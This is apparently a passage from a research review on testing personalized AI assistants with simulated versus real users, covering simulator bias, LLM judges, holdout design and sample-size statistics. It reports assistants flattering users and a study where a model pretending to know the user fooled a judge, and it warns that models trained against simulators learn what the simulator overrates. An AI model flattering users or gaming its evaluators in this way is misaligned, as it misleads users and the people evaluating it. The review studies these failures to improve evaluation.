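Some of this may come from the prompt, which told GPT-4o to reflect its personal traits and preferences while chatting. But the prompt also asked for casual messages of at most 50 words, and the messages were still polished and wordy. Restating the persona makes the personalization test too easy to pass. If a simulated Ruth keeps bringing up her nursing career and her dislike of crowds, an assistant can adapt to her without learning anything from her past choices.

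GPT-4o also chose a narrower range of topics, favoring familiar debates about remote work, work-life balance and universal basic income. Only real participants brought up events after GPT-4o's training ended, or abortion, Israel and Palestine, and British immigration, which models trained to be cautious tend to avoid. Simulated users resembled each other far more than real participants did, most of all when they discussed their emotional wellbeing. A model could do well in those simulated conversations without being tested on the problems that real people wanted to discuss.

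The assistants responded to simulated users with answers that were more flattering, more specific and more opinionated than those they gave people. The difference in how opinionated the answers were was 1.25 points out of 10. Simulating the users therefore changed how the assistants behaved as well as how that behavior was judged.

Users and models also influenced each other differently when the users were simulated. Kirk and colleagues estimated how far flattery from one side predicted flattery from the other in the next turn, after allowing for how flattering that side had already been. With real people, each side's flattery encouraged the other's, and the coefficient from user to model was 0.151. With simulated users it was −0.084, so the model became slightly less flattering when the user became more so. Both effects are small per turn, but a developer who tested a model only with users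 simulated by GPT-4o could conclude that it counters a tendency that it reinforces with real people.

Flattery, specific advice and firm opinions raised a model's chance of coming first by about the same amount whether GPT-4o or people were judging. But GPT-4o placed less value than people did on an assistant acting like a friend, even though its own messages were friendlier than theirs.

### Personalized answers judged by people and by models

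Zhang and colleagues used real users' past conversations from WildChat, but those users took no part in the judging. The study split personalization into three stages, in which a model infers lasting facts about a user, selects the facts that matter for a new request, and uses them in its answer. Three annotators from Prolific checked each stage.

More than half of the doubtful facts from the first stage were generalizations from thin evidence. Another 16% treated details of a task as facts about the user. For example, a model inferred from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

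In the second stage, the annotators and five language models decided whether each fact should affect the answer to a given request. The annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, and the models marked 40% to 60%. Average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.597 between models and 0.426 between annotators, but only 0.300 between models and annotators. The models therefore agreed with each other because they made similar mistakes, at least by the annotators' standards.

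Training a small Qwen model on human annotators' labels helped it identify which facts about a user were relevant to a question. Of the facts it marked as relevant on test questions, the share that the annotators had also marked rose from 27% to 61%. Before training, for example, it marked a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about musical modes and scales, but after training it did not.

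In the third stage, each of the five models wrote a generic answer and a personalized one that used facts the annotators considered relevant. Annotators and models then compared the two answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one). The annotators' average was 3.18, just above neutral, and they rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. The model judges favored the personalized answers more strongly, with averages from 3.41 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.02 for Llama 3.3 70B.

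One reason was that some judges rewarded answers for mentioning a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", whether or not the rest of the answer had changed. The annotators were indifferent to such phrases. Models that used them more often in their answers also rewarded them more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned user facts in only 5% of its answers and marked other models down for mentioning them, which the annotators did not do.

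The judges that rewarded such phrases had the same quirk as Ruth's simulator. *APM* (2026) shows how easily such judges are fooled. Its researchers told a Qwen model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no user information. A judge with no profile to check against then rated the answers 369% higher for personalization, at about 8.9 out of 10 instead of 1.9. Training on such a judge's ratings could teach a model to imitate personalization without adapting to anyone.

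The annotators read a WildChat user's profile and decided which answer was better for that person, as the Prolific participants did for PERSONA. The 54.6% therefore measures what three strangers considered helpful, and the users themselves might have disagreed. The annotators agreed only modestly with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.325. Llama's ratings correlated with the annotators' average at 0.376, so it predicted which answers they would like more about as well as any judge in the study, but it exaggerated the benefit the most. Zhang and colleagues write that the person an answer is meant for should ideally judge it.

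### Customers with a task to complete

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* made a matched comparison with a more objective outcome. In the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, a program checks whether the AI agent has left the company's database in the right state. The researchers used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout and ran all 165 tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators. The people also followed written instructions, so the study compared how people and simulators pursue the same goal, not what they personally want.

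The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%. A conversation about returning an air purifier illustrates why. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the real participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it had lost the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. People also accused the agent of being useless or unreasonable more often when things went wrong.

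The four simulators trained to behave like people produced success rates below 63.6%. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that more realistic simulated users lower an assistant's apparent performance. Because a simulator that follows instructions poorly can also lower the score, a lower score is not evidence of realism unless people produce a similar one.

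When the researchers told the GPT-5 mini simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the simulator expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. The researchers tested only one such prompt, on 50 tasks, so another might do better.

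Simulated feedback was also too generous. When GPT-5.1 rated the participants' conversations, its average score for whether the agent felt human was more than one level higher than theirs on a three-level scale, though it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the agent had completed the task. The program's check was also a poor guide to participants' opinions, since they considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures. Training an agent to pass that check with a simulated customer could therefore prepare it for customers who are easier than real ones and optimize it for a result that real customers don't care about.

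In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from simulated success rates would not correct them. Changing the simulator alone moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An average over all users would hide this difference, and a personalized model developed on such simulators might serve those groups worst.

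### The range of real users' behavior

A simulator can produce believable users and still leave out many kinds of people. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in 24 simulators. They took the user's goal from each of thousands of real WildChat conversations about coding or writing, and had each simulator pursue those goals. A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. A clustering program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups.

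If P is the distribution of real users over these groups and Q is the distribution of simulated ones, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The measure is 0 if both distributions are the same. Two samples of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest general-purpose model, differed from real users by 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. In coding conversations, it rarely reproduced the terse, businesslike commands many people give, and its simulated users often said thanks, hello and goodbye.

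The simulators were often more like each other than like people. Divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of the comparisons between two simulators. This helps explain why a cross-simulator test can miss so much. *Wrong Together* (2026) also examines this risk in simulated opinion surveys. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced divergence from people only slightly, to 0.226 for coding and 0.459 for writing.

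Some evidence is more favorable to simulators. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators read pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated session 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This is consistent with the results of Mehri and colleagues, because each session can look plausible by itself while the whole set has too many users of one kind. In their tests, a simple classifier given thousands of examples could tell real from simulated behavior at least 90% of the time for every simulator.

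GPT-4o is also an old model, and Kirk and colleagues say their results describe a common but basic method, not the best possible simulation. Newer simulators imitate PRISM participants' messages fairly well. On a measure of behavioral likeness covering 128 participants, Phan and colleagues report 80.1 out of 100 for their own trained simulator and 79.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *HumanLM* (2026), 111 people wrote replies to Reddit posts and then compared them with replies from three simulators. They judged the specially trained simulator's reply most similar to their own 41.4% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Both tests measure how closely simulators match what people write, not whether they predict which of several answers people would prefer.

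*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) comes closer to measuring individual preferences. It gave a judge separate rules for each of five people who had rated their conversations with role-playing chatbots. The judge ranked pairs of answers as the person did 61.3% of the time when it could also read the person's next message, and 55.1% of the time when it couldn't. These figures correspond to Kendall's τ values of about 0.23 and 0.10, almost the same as GPT-4o's results with the PRISM participants.

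## Real-user holdouts and cheaper checks

GPT-4o predicted poorly what each PRISM participant liked, even with a detailed profile. To show that a model suits individuals, researchers need those individuals to judge it, but few ask them to. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 personalization papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Eighteen used datasets of synthetic users, 17 used language models as judges, and only two ran studies with real end users.

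### Designing the holdout

Each person in a real-user holdout should judge answers meant for them. If a neighbor judges on Ruth's behalf, the test measures what the neighbor thinks Ruth would want. Zhang and colleagues write that quality should "ultimately be judged by the user being personalized for".

Participants should also bring their own questions, since simulators tend to pick safe and familiar topics. Balepur and colleagues did this with MyScholarQA, a system that infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists each brought five papers and three questions. They were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. In the rest, the researchers identified nine common faults that their automatic measures had missed, such as overstating a user's expertise. The researchers then asked four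 language models to predict which outputs the participants had liked. None did significantly better than always giving the more common answer.

At an earlier stage of the same project, tests with simulated and real users gave very different results. Judges that read a synthetic user's papers preferred the personalized suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, while five people who tried an early version liked about 60% of each. The group was very small, but the simulated result gave no indication that personalized and generic suggestions might be equally popular.

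Recruiting at random does not guarantee variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how much users differed in their interests and habits. WildChat's real users were less varied than the invented users in two of three synthetic datasets, partly because many asked only about coding. After the researchers filtered the WildChat users and selected for variety, the remaining users were more varied than those in any of the three synthetic datasets. A team may therefore need quotas for different kinds of user, and should then weight the results to match the people it serves.

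The comparison should include a model trained on everyone's pooled choices, because beating an untrained model doesn't show that personalization helped. Participants must not know which model wrote which answer. Kirk and colleagues changed the models' anonymous labels in every round, so nobody could carry an impression of "Model A" from one round to the next. About 6.7% of their conversations contained a technical error, so a team should decide in advance how to handle such failures.

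Holding out test data is harder for personalized models than for ordinary ones, because the model needs some of Ruth's choices to adapt to her. The simplest solution is to divide each person's choices by date, using the earlier ones to personalize the model and the later ones to test it. Developers must not use the later choices to pick settings, prompts or the final version of the model, or to improve the simulator. An outside group can enforce this by keeping the later choices and returning only the final scores.

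### Benchmarks that use some human data

Several projects have some of these features but not all. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) holds out the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users and lets the model learn from their earlier ones. The questions come from real users and the split by date is sound, but a language model judges the answers. Ten recruits judged 50 turns each to check its verdicts.

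*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did the opposite, using human judges and invented users. It expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 personas and kept 200 for the benchmark. Language models answered each question with different amounts of information about the persona, and nine evaluators then chose the answer that was most helpful and fitted the persona best. The benchmark has 8,298 such cases, and a model passes a case if it picks the same answer as the majority of evaluators. GPT-4.1, the best model tested, passed 80% of cases overall and about 70% of the hardest ones, where guessing would give 50%.

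Human evaluators supplied PersonaFeedback's labels, so a model cannot do well on it merely by sharing a simulator's tastes. But the evaluators chose on behalf of fictional users. They also chose between existing answers, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model writes new ones. For the two harder levels, the researchers discarded pairs on which the evaluators agreed too little. This gives the benchmark a clear answer key but removes many of the close questions of taste on which real users would differ.

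| Project | Source of the questions | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | The participants | The same participants |
| Balepur and colleagues | The participants | The same participants |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | Real users' later conversations | A language model, with a check by ten people |
| Zhang and colleagues | An existing set of prompts, matched with real users | Three annotators, on the users' behalf |
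| Tao and colleagues | Language models and a public chat dataset | Nine evaluators, on behalf of invented personas |

### Recorded choices and live trials

A team can build a holdout from choices that people have already made, as in PRISM, or run a live trial in which people judge new answers. Recorded choices cost little to use, and any lab can repeat the test. But they cover only the answers people saw. PRISM records which answers its participants preferred in 2023, so it can't show whether they would prefer an answer that a new model writes today.

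One statistical method reuses old recorded answers to evaluate a new model, giving more weight to the answers that the new model would be likely to write. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this method with five chatbots and 4,961 prompts. Two versions put pairs of chatbots in the right order 38% and 47% of the time, no better than guessing, because the recorded answers were too unlike what the other chatbots would write. Generating new answers and scoring them with a corrected judge gave the right order 94% of the time. GPT-5 stood in for people in this experiment, so it shows a statistical problem with reusing old answers but provides little evidence about human taste.

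Live trials avoid the circularity, but they are slow and hard to repeat. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) points out that recruitment can take prohibitively long when a study needs people with a particular illness or job, and that traits occur together in real people, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. With simulated users, a researcher can change one trait and keep the rest of the description fixed, although unstated traits may still change because of user drift. Isolating a trait helps explain why a model fails, but it isn't necessary for finding out whether the people who use the model like it.

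Teams can make live trials more repeatable by including the same reference model every time and publishing the models' answers along with users' verdicts. Each trial then adds to the recorded choices. Simulators are not perfectly repeatable either, because companies change and withdraw the commercial models behind them.

Privacy is a concern with both kinds of holdout. Recorded conversations may contain sensitive details, and annotators who judge on a user's behalf have to read them. When people judge their own answers, fewer strangers need to see the data. Privacy concerns also depend on the kind of data. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the acceptability of personalization at an average of 74 out of 100 when it was based on preferences they had stated or choices they had made, and 53 when it inferred preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.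 A holdout made of explicit choices therefore uses information that people are relatively willing to give.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose people prefer the personalized model p of the time, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting that p differs from 50%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent decisions required is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

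The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a true win rate of 55%, n is about 780.

One person's decisions are not independent, so a real trial needs more. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 11 decisions per person, as in the human trial of *FSPO*, and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2. The trial then needs about 1,560 decisions from 142 people.

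| True win rate | Independent decisions needed | Decisions needed at 11 per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2,180 | 4,360 | 396 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,560 | 142 |
| 60% | 194 | 388 | about 35 |

Asking each person more questions helps only up to a point. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, those decisions are worth at most ten independent ones, so detecting a 55% win rate requires at least 78 people, however many questions each person answers. With 30 questions each, it requires 102. If the correlation is 0.3, 11 questions each require about 285 people. The true correlation is rarely known in advance, so it is worth estimating in a pilot study.

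The 53% row is the relevant one for deciding whether personalization is worthwhile. When PRISM participants picked the individual or the pooled model's first answer as best, they chose the individual model's about 53% of the time. Only about 1,200 choices went to one of these two models, so a borderline difference is not surprising.

Sessions with 142 people would cost about £1,500 at the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, not counting recruitment fees and staff time, so cost is a weak objection to one final test.

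People's verdicts can be inconsistent, but random slips, unlike a simulator quirk, don't favor either model. Suppose people would give the same verdict 79% of the time if asked twice, about as often as PRISM participants' ratings agreed with their own rankings. If random slips cause the disagreements, each verdict has about a 12% chance of being a slip. A true win rate of 60% would then appear as 57.6%, and the number of independent decisions required would rise from 194 to about 340. A team can allow for these slips by asking some questions twice.

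### Cheaper checks, from weakest to strongest

Cheaper checks can catch many failures before a team pays for a trial. They differ mainly in how much of the original simulator they replace.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New personas, same simulator | A model that learned peculiarities of its training users | Anything the simulator rewards in every user |
| New prompt, same simulator | Reactions to the exact wording of the instructions | The simulator's general tastes |
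| Another language model as user and judge | Quirks private to the first model | Quirks that language models share |
| A simulator fine-tuned on human messages | Reliance on unusually tidy and cooperative users | Errors about which answers people prefer |
| Recorded human choices | Tastes that differ from people's, including shared quirks | Reactions to answers nobody has seen |

Testing on new personas is a weak check, even if the personas seem more lifelike. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found that a simulator with no persona sometimes predicted an assistant's success rate better than several simulators with personas. It therefore recommends comparing simulated outcomes directly with human ones instead of relying on how natural a simulated user sounds.

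When a team changes the language model, it should replace the judge as well as the simulated user. Suh and colleagues suggest that testing with other simulators can be a practical proxy for performance with people, although in their study one assistant's gain on such a test did not carry over to people.

Recorded choices come last because they are the only check in the table that uses real people's judgments. A researcher can test the simulator by checking whether it picks the answers that people picked. For a model trained with DPO, the researcher can also compute the model's implicit score for each recorded answer and check whether the scores rank each pair as the person did.

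Researchers cannot easily use recorded human verdicts to train an automatic judge of new answers. Zhang and colleagues trained several small reward models on their annotators' ratings of personalized answers, but the models' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, no better than the stronger commercial models did without this training.

### Correcting simulated verdicts with human ones

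Simulated verdicts can still be useful in the final test if the researcher measures the error in those verdicts. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, recommends collecting at least some human responses, so that simulated subjects "amplify, rather than fully replace, human subjects".

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a way to do this. Suppose a simulator judges thousands of comparisons and the personalized model wins 0.83 of them. People judge a random 300 of the same comparisons and prefer the model in 0.68. On those 300, the simulator prefers it in 0.82. The simulator is therefore 0.14 too generous, and the corrected win rate is

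$$0.83 + (0.68 - 0.82) = 0.69$$

The human verdicts correct the bias, while the simulated ones show whether the 300 comparisons were slightly easier or harder than the rest. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a refined version called PPI++:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{all} - \hat p_{300})$$

Here Ȳ is the human win rate, the two p̂ terms are the simulator's win rates on all the comparisons and on the 300, and λ is the weight given to the simulator. At λ = 1 the result is 0.69, and at λ = 0 it is the human win rate, 0.68. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

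The gain in precision depends on the correlation r between human and simulated verdicts on the same comparisons. With a very large number of simulated verdicts and the best λ, n human decisions give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − r²) human decisions would give alone. The table applies this to 300 human decisions, assuming the two answers are equally popular overall.

| Source of the predictions | Agreement with people | r | Value of 300 human decisions |
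|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading PRISM participants' conversations | 61% | 0.22 | 315 |
| GPT-5.2, on general chatbot comparisons | 68% | 0.37 | 347 |
| Participants' own ratings, predicting their rankings | 79% | 0.57 | 444 |

The GPT-5.2 figure comes from *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), which used the model's verdicts to estimate win rates. Even a simulator that predicted people's choices as accurately as their own ratings did would add the equivalent of only 144 decisions. For personalization, prediction-powered inference currently helps mainly by removing bias from the simulated score, and it does not greatly reduce the number of people needed.

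The choice of λ matters for the same reason. If human and simulated verdicts vary about equally, fixing λ at 1 makes the estimate less precise than one based on the human verdicts alone whenever r is below 0.5. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* tries to improve the estimate by training a classifier to find the comparisons on which GPT-5.2 and people are likely to agree.

*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) notes that a useless predictor does no harm, since the method then falls back on the human sample. It also notes that a set of personas may resemble a population as a whole without any persona matching a particular participant, leaving no simulated verdict to pair with that person's choice. A holdout can avoid this by giving the simulator each participant's own profile.

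### Measuring the correction again after training

The 0.14 in the example is the simulator's error for one version of the model. Suppose the team trains that model further against the same simulator, and the simulated win rate rises from 0.83 to 0.90. Subtracting the old 0.14 gives 0.76, which looks like a clear improvement on the earlier 0.69. The team then has people judge 300 comparisons with the new version. People prefer it in 0.66 of them, while the simulator prefers it in 0.89. The error is now 0.23, so the corrected win rate is 0.67, slightly lower than before. The old correction made this small loss look like a gain of seven points because further training had taught the model to produce more of what the simulator overrates.

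Similar failures occur even when no model has trained on the judge's verdicts. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions. A common measure of a judge's accuracy is J, the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. When Fiedler applied the same correction for judge error to both models, one comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. In simulations where the difference in J was large enough, a shared correction was worse than no correction.

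Landesberg and Narayan propose auditing each new model. They fitted a correction to one chatbot's answers, then checked whether the average remaining error was zero on a small sample from each of the others. The correction held for three of them, but the corrected score was much too high for a fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful. A team that finds such an error can fit a new correction or decline to report a score.

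This kind of audit is cheaper than a full trial, but it still requires people to judge the new model's answers. Researchers can save money by skipping the audit between rounds of training, as long as they don't report corrected scores for those rounds.

### Holdouts that wear out

A holdout loses value each time a team uses it to make a choice. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model, and people like each one exactly as much as the ordinary model. With 780 independent decisions per version, the top score will average about 53% through luck alone, and with 300 it will average about 55%. If the team reported the top score as its final result, it would be presenting noise as an improvement, even though no simulator was involved.

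To prevent this, a team can use one part of the human data to choose a version and a second part, only once, to test it. It should also report how many versions it compared. Recorded holdouts become unreliable faster than live ones because teams score every version against the same human judgments. If the data are public, they may also end up in the training text of later models. Live trials collect new judgments each time, but picking the best of many results still inflates the score.

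Holdouts also go out of date. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of returning PRISM participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. Even if their stated preferences stay the same, people who use chatbots daily may ask different questions and expect better answers. A long-running holdout therefore needs new participants and new questions from time to time.

### What a high correlation with human ratings shows

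Some researchers respond to concerns about circularity by reporting that their automatic judge agrees closely with people. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for a method that changes a chatbot's personality by altering its internal activity as it writes. The method is also called PERSONA but is unrelated to the benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each answer showed a trait such as outgoingness. To address concerns about "evaluation circularity", the researchers had three experts rate 200 of the answers without knowing how they had been produced. For each of ten traits, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.88 or higher, and those of a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.87 or higher.

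This is good evidence that the judges can recognize a trait. Their average scores were also close to the experts', so the judges were not too generous overall. But each correlation comes from only 20 answers, so a value of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.95.

The answers were also unusually easy to tell apart. The researchers generated them at four trait strengths, from suppressed to strongly exaggerated, and a wide range of scores raises a correlation. If the answers differed only a quarter as much and the judge's random errors stayed the same size, the study's average correlation of 0.91 would fall to about 0.48. Answers from two competing personalized models usually differ much less than answers that suppress a trait and answers that exaggerate it.

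Recognizing a trait is also a different task from predicting a preference. Three experts can agree that an answer is outgoing without knowing whether Ruth wants an outgoing assistant. Similar correlations therefore can't rule out circularity in a personalization study. The average gap between the judge's verdicts and users' verdicts would be more useful evidence, if measured separately for every model in the comparison, including the one trained on the simulator.

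### Approval and lasting benefit

Even a well-designed holdout measures what people approve of at the time. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, training on people's choices raised a model's score for flattery and undue agreement by half a point on a ten-point scale. Each extra point was associated with participants' ratings that were 2.25 points higher out of 100, after allowing for length. The association was more than twice as large for concrete, tailored content, at 4.88 points, so people were not mainly rewarding flattery. But training a model on such ratings encourages both. The researchers cite evidence that flattering assistants make people behave less considerately and that assistants posing as companions can lead to emotional dependence.

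Participants' behavior in the study also often didn't match their stated preferences. The model a participant wrote to first or most was the one they said they preferred only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. Behavior isn't necessarily a better measure of benefit, since someone may write more to an assistant because it repeatedly fails to answer their question.

Balepur and colleagues likewise warn that users have to guess how useful a report will be. They recommend longer studies and measures such as the time people take and the citations they open. Researchers could ask Ruth which travel answer she prefers when she reads them, then ask again after her trip. If the answers she liked at first often led to disappointing holidays, her first verdicts would be a poor target for training, even though they came from Ruth herself. A simulator could answer the second question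 too, but its answer would be another prediction rather than a report of a real trip.
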